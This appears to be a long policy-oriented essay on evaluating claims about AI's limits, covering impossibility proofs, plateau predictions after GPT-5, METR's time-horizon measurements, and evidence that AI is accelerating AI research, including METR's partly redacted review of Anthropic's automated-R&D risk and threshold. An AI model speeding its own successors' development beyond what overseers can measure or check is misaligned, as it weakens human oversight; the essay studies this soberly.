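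The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw examples from a source, D, and each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. From these she must find a program of limited length that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of acceptable responses to s, and B is the set of all possible responses. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε is a small margin above it. Ingenia's method does not have to work every time. These weak requirements are meant to strengthen the proof, because if she cannot meet them, she cannot build a mind.

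The next step links her task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem computer scientists already know to be intractable. The solver is given strings of zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver must determine which is true.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method exists for Ingenia to use, because it would quickly solve a problem that nobody can solve quickly. Anyone could give the method the labelled strings as if they were examples of human behaviour. If it returned a program that beat chance, the first case would hold, and if it kept failing, the second would.

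Guerzhoy objects that the labelled strings are not examples of human behaviour. A method might learn well from what people do but fail on arbitrary strings, and such a method would be no use for solving Perfect-vs-Chance. The argument works only if Ingenia's method must succeed on every source of examples that a computer could efficiently generate. D means human behaviour in the informal part of the paper, but it means any such source in the formal proof. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known for decades. A fast method may still be able to learn human behaviour.

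He shows the problem by replacing "human-like intelligence" in the proof with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet", a large labelled collection. Every step works as before. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to recognise those photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij had stressed that the proof covers only sources from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. Guerzhoy replies that this still includes sources full of strings that no person would produce. Human behaviour is highly structured (a chess player's moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess), and a learning method whose built-in tendencies suit that structure may succeed where a blind search would fail.

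Guerzhoy does not claim that developers can build human-like AI by learning from data, and he points out that nobody has proved they can, either. The proof against this might be repairable. Someone could describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it, or some part of it, is hard to learn. People can carry out encryption, for example, and a learner that saw only the scrambled results might never work out how they were produced. But people do such things with pen and paper or a computer, and a learner that also saw the intermediate steps might have a much easier task.

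Most outward signs favoured the proof. It had six authors and a journal had published it, while its critic wrote alone. An official could still have asked van Rooij which assumption the proof needed, and whether the same steps would rule out anything that AI already does. The second question is unusually useful for a novice because the answer depends on facts that anyone with a phone can check. The official could have seen, without following the mathematics, that a proof that also rules out photo recognition has an error somewhere. The proof's defenders would then have had to explain why it was unfair to substitute photo recognition into the proof.

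### Counting a model's steps

Varin Sikka of Stanford University and Vishal Sikka of the company Vianai Systems argue in *Hallucination Stations* (2025) that a language model cannot properly do a task that needs more steps than the model performs. A model given N tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, performs roughly N² × d calculations. One small model they tested made 109,243,372,873 calculations for every 17-token prompt, whether the question was hard or easy.

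"Hallucination Stations" presents a theorem about prompts of N tokens that contain a task needing on the order of n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N. According to the theorem, a model given such a prompt "will unavoidably hallucinate", meaning that it will produce false or baseless output. The paper adds that one AI agent cannot reliably check another's work on such tasks. If true, this would be a serious problem for any government planning to use agents that way.

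However, the count covers a single token of output, and models can write thousands. Each token adds computation, so the total depends on how many the model writes. Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models, which write many extra tokens, in one paragraph near the end. They say that "intuitively" they don't believe the extra tokens help enough, because each step still has the same limit and the models cannot write enough of them. They promise a more rigorous analysis later. The paper's theorem therefore applies to models that answer at once, and its claim about reasoning models, which companies were already selling, rests on intuition.

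One of the paper's main examples also fails under the paper's own assumptions. Multiplying two square grids of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, takes n³ multiplications by the ordinary method. A prompt that contains both grids must hold at least 2n² numbers, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is always more than n³. For grids of 100 by 100, the task needs a million multiplications, and the model performs at least 400 million calculations even before multiplying by d. A model may still get the answer wrong, but not because it lacks the computation.

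Another example is a travelling salesperson who wants the shortest route through 20 cities. If a checker has to try every route, confirming that a proposed route is the shortest means comparing about 60 million billion routes. Sikka and Sikka state that condition, but checkers don't have to try every route. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 needs roughly 400 million steps, which an ordinary computer completes in seconds. For problems with no such shortcut, the limit applies to every computer and every person, so it gives no reason to distrust AI in particular.

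Sikka and Sikka concede that their argument covers only individual models, and that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". They also mention systems that combine a model with more rigorous software. These concessions remove most of the argument's practical consequences, since agents usually run programs and can use conventional software to check their work. For example, Lean, a program that verifies proofs, checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and Alpöge produced.

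A novice could have found these concessions on the last page of a short paper. On the same page, Sikka and Sikka reveal a commercial interest by referring to Vianai's own website as an example of work on overcoming the limits they describe. They also cite the Tower of Hanoi collapse from Apple's paper to support their doubts about reasoning models. An official who heard about both papers in the summer of 2025 might have counted two separate findings, one from theory and one from experiment, but on reasoning models the theoretical paper relied partly on the experimental one.

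A similar argument concerns false answers. Researchers proved in 2024 that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many possible inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that developers can make such errors too rare to matter if the training data are good enough. The two results are compatible because a system can fail on infinitely many inputs and still work in ordinary use, as would a calculator that fails only on numbers with more than a billion digits. An official who hears that AI will always make things up should ask for measurements of how often it does so on the questions the department will ask it.

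## Claims that progress is about to stop

A prediction that AI will soon stop improving takes years to check because it concerns models that nobody has built yet, whereas mathematicians can start checking an impossibility proof as soon as it appears. The best-known prediction of this kind dates from 2022. Critics have revived it after several disappointments since then, changing the claim each time.

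### The wall of 2022

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling laws summarise past models and might not hold for future ones. He wrote that larger models were becoming more fluent but not more truthful or better at reasoning, and that the field was perhaps already near the point of diminishing returns. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules, as an algebra program does.

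Marcus gave no date or test score by which to judge the essay, but taken literally, its title soon looked mistaken. GPT-3.5, a leading model of 2022, had a time horizon of 36 seconds, according to Obsolete's August 2025 newsletter article *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, roughly 4,000 times as long.

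Some of the essay's claims have held up better than its title. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave governments much the same warning about scaling laws four years later. Developers have also since paired neural networks with rule-based software, as when Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on a conventional proof checker. Marcus could fairly call this a version of what he recommended, though his opponents could reply that a neural network did the creative part. The essay might have given a research funder good advice in 2022, but a ministry that read it as a forecast would have been badly unprepared for the next four years.

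### Smaller gains from larger training runs

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pre-training runs had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote online that "there is no wall."

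The scaling laws have predicted diminishing returns from the beginning. Each tenfold increase in computation brings a gain of roughly the same size, so if one gain costs $100 million, the next costs about $1 billion and the one after that about $10 billion, unless chips get cheaper. A breakdown of the laws would mean that a tenfold increase now brought a smaller gain than before, and the news reports gave no figure showing this. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which kept pace with the scaling laws, though OpenAI later dropped it.

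Sutskever's claim correctly described where developers could best spend their money, but it was a poor guide to whether AI would stall. A month after the reports, OpenAI announced its second generation of reasoning models, which raised the best scores on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science benchmarks by more than ten percentage points. Obsolete adds that the first generation had done the same months earlier.

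Training by reinforcement learning may also reach a limit. An early-2026 forecast, *METR Time Horizons*, expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. A company that spends little on a method can increase that spending tenfold within months, but once the method takes up much of the budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget does. This prediction is more useful to officials than Marcus's claim about a wall because it includes a cause, a period and something to measure. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

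### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, wrote that "just scaling up is coming to an end", and Marcus wrote that AI had reached a point of diminishing returns. *New Scientist*, *The New Yorker* and the *Financial Times* ran headlines in which they suggested that progress was slowing or asked whether it was.

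In *The New York Times* a few weeks later, Marcus argued that GPT-5 showed decisively that gains from scaling had slowed, that general intelligence by 2027 now seemed remote, and that governments should rethink policies built on inflated expectations. He estimated that general intelligence would take another 8 to 15 years, arriving between 2033 and 2040. The following spring, the median estimate from the experts on the LEAP panel was 2050, even though they were told to assume that it would arrive. The definitions may differ, but a minister who took Marcus to mean that general intelligence was far off would have misunderstood him.

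One objection was that GPT-5 did not test scaling. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on the model, said that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much pre-training computation as the last, and that GPT-5 had not, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, a newsletter article published the day after the launch. Altman said OpenAI had aimed for usefulness and a low price. GPT-5 could therefore hardly show that scaling had stopped working, though OpenAI's preference for spending its money in other ways does support the narrower claim from 2024. The newsletter's writer said in the article that their initial description of GPT-5 as "surprisingly incremental" had been too hasty.

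Obsolete objected that people had compared GPT-4 with models that were years old but GPT-5 with rivals that were weeks or months old. It added that they had relied on benchmarks that left little room for improvement. On one exam-style test, scores rose from 44% for GPT-3 to 86% for GPT-4, so no later model could gain more than 14 points. On a harder test, which uses real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of them and GPT-5 solved 65%.

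Obsolete gives time horizons for the three generations of model, from which the pace between them follows:

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success | Increase over the previous generation | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 33 times in 34 months | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 times in 29 months | 6.1 months |

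Obsolete concedes that the second increase was smaller than the first (27 versus 33) and calls this a relative slowdown. But the second increase took five months less, so the average pace was slightly faster.

Most users were comparing GPT-5 with its latest rivals. The previous record time horizon was 1 hour 50 minutes, held by Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, according to a post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). GPT-5's horizon was only about 25% longer, but Grok 4 had come out only a month earlier.

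GPT-5 also disappointed people who had expected progress to accelerate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by then. He calculated that they had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. So GPT-5 was evidence against the fastest forecasts as well as against a plateau.

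### What the White House concluded

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", meaning warnings that AI would escape human control or destroy most jobs. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes much of the post, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, sets out his reasons. Sacks argued that five American companies were competing closely and their models kept overtaking one another, so no single AI had begun improving itself and left the rest behind. He said free, modifiable models offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost, and he expected specialised products to share the profits with general models. He added that models still needed people to give them context, check their output and set their goals.

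The first three reasons concern competition, and rival companies can compete closely while all improve quickly. Only the last concerns limits, and it describes current models, which Sacks said were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. He also wrote that the race was highly dynamic and that the situation could change. His conclusion that general intelligence itself was overhyped went further than his reasons supported.

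Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent general intelligence had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong". He cited only GPT-5 as evidence and promised to explain later. Critics replied that OpenAI had given the name to a cheap, fast model. OpenAI had not yet released a more capable model that had reached the gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad the month before. The critics also objected that "imminent" gave no date. Most people who thought general intelligence might come soon had named 2027 or later, so nothing that happened in August 2025 could prove them wrong.

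Whether Krishnan was right depends on what he meant by "imminent". If he meant within a year, he was right, since the LEAP panel still treated general intelligence as a future event in May 2026. If he meant within a few years, the question remains open, but the evidence since then has mostly been against him. Horizons have grown from about two hours to about a week, and AI has helped solve two Millennium problems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

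It is harder to establish how much GPT-5's reception changed policy. Obsolete notes that soon after Sacks's post, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China its H20 chips, which run AI models well but train them less efficiently than Nvidia's best chips. But the newsletter Transformer had already reported, the day after GPT-5's launch, that a backlog of licence applications was delaying H20 shipments to China. The government therefore seems to have been moving towards sales before the launch. A think-tank researcher told the *Financial Times* that the administration's efforts to spread American AI abroad probably reflected a changed belief about a sudden leap to general intelligence. This suggests that technical beliefs influenced policy, but it is one outsider's interpretation.

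### How METR times tasks and fits the curve

Time horizons became the main yardstick in this dispute because they cover many generations of models, whereas models reach the top of most benchmarks within a few years. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the source of the seven-month doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), by the University of California, Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, describes and criticises the later version in use until the autumn of 2026. It reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

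The tasks are pieces of software work, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data, and METR checks automatically whether each attempt succeeded. It pays software engineers to do the tasks, typically collecting about four attempts at each, and times the successful ones. It combines the times with a geometric mean, so successes in one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get a usable time this way, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's figure instead.

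Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the time the task takes people, t, in minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

A more capable system has a higher α, and β measures how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When that chance is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

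GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which give a success curve with α = 4.01 and β = 0.565. On this curve, it would succeed at about 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. The measure ignores how long the AI takes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours.

An AI system with a 50% time horizon of two hours tends to be reliably good at some two-hour tasks and reliably bad at others, rather than having an even chance at each. If success on each attempt were independent, METR's usual kind of curve would predict that repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time. A department that buys an AI system therefore needs to find out which of its own tasks the system can do reliably.

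METR updated the measure on 20 November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal, relaying a report by The Information, gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months. That means growth of about ten times a year, compared with 3.3 times for a seven-month doubling time. Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's report attributes a four-month doubling time to the original chart, but the original paper's main figure was seven months. An official comparing the two news stories could have concluded that the pace had barely changed.

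Policymakers can now roughly check the plateau claim against these numbers. If progress had stopped with GPT-5, the longest horizon would still be about two hours. Doubling every seven months from August 2025 would have brought it to about 10 hours by November 2026, and doubling every 135 days, the rate Greenblatt had measured, to about 24 hours. The reported horizon, a 40-hour working week, is longer than any of these. The comparison is inexact because METR has changed its tasks twice since GPT-5 came out, but no plausible adjustment would reduce 40 hours to two.

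### How accurate the horizons are

Some of the uncertainty comes from the figures for how long the tasks take humans. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis published on 29 November, tested how much errors in these times matter. If METR's engineers were on average faster or slower than others by as much as individual engineers typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

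The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that multiplies all the times by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error equals about four months of progress. For an official planning several years ahead, the trend therefore matters more than any one horizon.

An error that grew with task length would change the slope. For instance, METR may have assigned its best engineers to the hardest tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary engineer, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without unreleased METR data, and asked for it.

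Nguyen and Fithian criticise the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimate the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increased with length among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

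GPT-4's horizon of four or five minutes falls within the flat stretch, so part of GPT-5's 27-fold improvement in the table above may have required little gain in ability. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and put the results on the same scale, their chart was almost the same as METR's. They do not dispute the exponential growth. They mainly object to treating each minute on the chart as a reliable measure of human work, and they warn that longer tasks could bring further flat or steep stretches.

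Other critics noted how few tasks decided the result. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. GPT-5's horizon lay in that range. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity contests, which developers could train their models to solve. A new problem arose in the spring of 2026, when models succeeded at some of the longest tasks METR had. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, and quoted David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The November tasks are long enough to test stronger models, but METR had to estimate how long people would take to do them, so the most striking figures have the least direct measurement behind them.

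### Work that needs judgement

METR reported in its first paper on time horizons that AI models performed much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. It also acknowledges on its methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that scores are lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. Reinforcement learning helps explain the difference because it works best when a computer can check the result immediately.

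In November 2026, METR asked models to design new tests and to score philosophical arguments. The models scored the arguments worse than people did, and METR's staff judged none of the model-designed tests useful. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but they suggest that the weakness is shrinking. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist long sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

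The sharpest criticism now concerns the gap between tests and everyday work. Naam reconstructed an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model of 1 September 2026. He compared it with the horizons OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work, about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. That comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the companies may have measured weaker models. His ratios of 33 and 41, which compare test and workplace horizons for the same models, are fairer. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff gave the models were impossible, which would make the company figures too low.

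He says OpenAI's internal horizon rose between June and October, though much more slowly than the projections, and he does not claim that AI has stopped improving. An official could accept his finding and still expect AI to do far more office work in a few years than it does today.

### What an official could have concluded in August 2025

In the week of GPT-5's launch, the most useful evidence was a published trend. In March 2025, METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. If the long-run trend of doubling every seven months continued, the horizon would reach about 85 minutes by August. If it doubled every four months, which METR had mentioned as a possibility, it would reach about 130 minutes. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes. Critics cited GPT-5 as proof of a plateau, but it had beaten the long-run trend, and METR (2025) said that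 summer that progress might recently have been faster than that trend.

The records of individuals were less clear. Marcus said in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, but AI had improved enormously since. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but six months later one estimate put the share closer to 40%. Neither man's record justified accepting his next forecast without checking it.

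The debate was some help to officials, because one key premise was easy to check. An official could have asked OpenAI, without understanding neural networks, whether it had trained GPT-5 with far more computation than GPT-4. The answer would have shown that Fleuret's conclusion did not follow from GPT-5's results. Asking why OpenAI had chosen not to scale up would have shown that he was partly right, because larger pre-training runs had become a poor use of money.

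The participants had different interests. Fleuret worked for one of OpenAI's competitors, and Altman had raised expectations for a product he was selling. METR had no product, but it depended on developers for access, and OpenAI had just given it more than usual. Sacks's investment firm had moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he joined the White House, but he worked for an administration that wanted light regulation, which a plateau would have made easier to defend. Both sides included people who had spent years working on AI, so policymakers could not use credentials to choose between them either.

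Counting opinions would have misled the official most. Three well-known publications had run similar headlines within weeks, but all were reacting to the same launch, and mostly to the same comparison with recent rivals, so together they were closer to one piece of evidence than three. The 76% of AI researchers who doubted that scaling would produce general intelligence had answered a different question, months before GPT-5 existed. Press quotations from experts could also give the wrong impression. The *Financial Times* quoted Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, on why people were turning from general intelligence to practical uses. It left out his next remark, that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly", and added it after he complained.

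## Claims that rest on evidence outsiders cannot see

When GPT-5 came out, anyone could compare it with a trend that METR had already published. A more important dispute in late 2026, over whether AI is speeding up AI research and whether that effect will build on itself, depends largely on figures that companies keep private. People who expect shortages of computing power, experiments or human judgement to stop the effect from building on itself are claiming a limit on AI progress. If they are wrong, governments may have a year or two to prepare for systems they expected in ten years.

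### The feedback loop

Developers already use AI to write code, run experiments and monitor training runs. A better model can do more of this work, so the next model arrives sooner and can do even more. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement once AI does most of the work of building its successors.

The loop speeds up only if research speed grows faster than the work each improvement takes. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones tend to take more work. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, each new model doubles the speed of research, and each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. The next three improvements would take 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months. If each took 2.5 times as much work as the last, the next three would take 15, 19 and 23 months, and progress would slow down even though AI was helping more each time.

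Those who expect the loop to speed up rely on evidence from inside the companies. Mowshowitz concedes that, judging only by released models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The acceleration becomes visible when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

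The acceleration also surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much of it, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An official learns more when evidence changes the minds of people who expected something else than when people who already believed a claim agree with it.

### The slowest part of the work

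The case for bottlenecks starts from arithmetic that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks and AI makes nine tenths of the work instant. The remaining tenth still takes a week, so the project runs ten times faster and no more, however good the AI becomes at the other nine tenths. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster,

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

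The formula shows why a large speedup in one activity can produce only a modest gain overall. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if they did write code eight times as fast, their work as a whole would be only about 1.4 times as fast if coding had taken a third of their time.

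Computing power could limit how much AI speeds up research. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them even if AI writes the code in a minute. Agents also use chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Judgement could be another limit, since somebody has to decide which experiments get the chips, and models still struggled to design useful tests for METR.

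A bottleneck may not show up until late. In the first example above, each model doubled the speed of research. If that speed can never exceed ten times the original, the improvements take 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 6.1, 9.1 and 13.7 months. The first four take as long as they would without a cap. Progress then slows, and the seventh improvement takes longer than the first. An official therefore cannot use proof that research has doubled in speed to decide which side is right about the years that follow.

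Those who expect the loop to continue reply that the remaining tenth of the work will shrink. If a later model takes over half of it, the maximum speedup rises from ten times to twenty. Researchers can also reorganise their work around the tasks AI now does quickly, for instance by using it to find methods that need fewer chips or to choose experiments more carefully. Opponents can answer that choosing what to try may be the last thing AI learns to do well, and that new chip factories take years to build.

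Even if AI could make research at most ten times faster, that would not be reassuring, because a decade's work could then fit into a year. Williams thinks the strongest sceptical arguments show at most that the change will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect, not that its direction will be different. An official who accepts the bottleneck argument still needs to know how much of the work AI cannot do, and the companies hold most of the figures that could show it.

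### What METR found at Anthropic

METR came closer to those figures than any earlier outside group that has published findings on the question. The people it sent to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 worked roughly as many hours as 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

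*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models and the date each model became available to most employees. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not offered the chance. Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's version of one created by Epoch AI. METR measured how fast the index has risen since October 2025 and compared that with its rise from March 2024 to October 2025:

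| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one. METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index mainly covers tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts that the finding carries over directly to more complex work.

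METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this guess substantially uncertain. At that share, if the overall pace has doubled, AI would add about 0.8 times the old pace and everything else 0.2. If the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI would add only about a quarter of the old pace, and if it is 3 times the old one, AI would add 1.6 times the old pace. METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

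METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. A shortage of chips has therefore not stopped Anthropic from speeding up so far, though this does not show what would happen if its supply stopped growing. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Sceptics can point to METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

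Readers cannot check how METR reached its view of bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. The table lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computation), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The two sides disagree most on these subjects.

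### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI published its own measurements on 18 November in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that its agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

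If agents had done 46% of OpenAI's research instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of about 1.85 times, up from 1.3 times for the 23% in March. The real gain could be smaller, because people must check the agents' work and redo what fails, or larger, because agents can run experiments that nobody would have had time for.

Agents' success rates differ greatly by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Both sides can therefore cite the same measurements, one stressing that success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and the other that three quarters of an important kind of programming still needs people. OpenAI itself says that humans remain central to AI development.

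An official would also want to know how OpenAI's staff chose the tasks. If researchers give agents only work that looks suitable, the success rate will be higher than it would be across all research tasks. As researchers assign harder tasks, the rate could fall even while the agents improve.

### What open argument can mean here

Goldman's test, which compares how well experts answer each other, works poorly when only one side has the evidence. A company researcher can meet any objection by saying that the internal data show otherwise. The critic cannot reply, and under Goldman's test this looks like a sign that the researcher knows more. The researcher does know more, but only because of where they work, and listeners still cannot tell whether the data support the reply. Officials should therefore not hold the critic's silence against them.

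Waiting may not help outsiders judge Todd's forecast for 2027, because they will be able to check it only if Anthropic publishes comparable figures then.

Outsiders can still examine and respond to part of METR's argument. METR published the range that other analyses gave, including the unfavourable figure of 1.4, and listed reasons why the true acceleration could be higher or lower. It could be lower, for example, if causes other than AI contributed or if the earlier period was unusually slow. Outsiders can also test released models themselves, as METR does in its separate work on time horizons.

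Anderson rates experts lower if they refuse to share data without good reason, so the companies' reasons for withholding evidence matter. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

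That last reason has some merit. If Anthropic has found a way to do research twice as fast, publishing it would help its rivals do the same, and its chief executive has asked the whole industry to slow down. But a company that cared only about its lead over competitors would redact the same passages, so outsiders cannot tell from the redactions which motive matters more. The reason also applies better to a training method, which rivals could copy, than to a rough estimate of how much research still needs people, which would be much less useful to them.

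Anthropic's August risk report shows how much the public can miss when it sees only a summary. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less certain private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Disclosing that uncertainty seems unlikely to have helped another developer build a better model.

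The difference mattered because Anthropic had committed to an early warning threshold for automated research. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November after reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy. She wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

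### What an evaluator can vouch for

An evaluator with access can tell the public whether the hidden evidence exists, whether the company has described it accurately, and whether the conclusion follows from it. METR has shown that it will report problems on each of these points. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to establish it. It criticised a staff survey for being too small and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

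METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. An official who heard only that METR agreed would have missed this reservation.

METR's reviews add evidence in one of the ways Goldman described, by looking for mistakes in another expert's reasoning. They add less than a fully separate investigation would, because METR sees only the data Anthropic provides. Midway through the November assessment, for example, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

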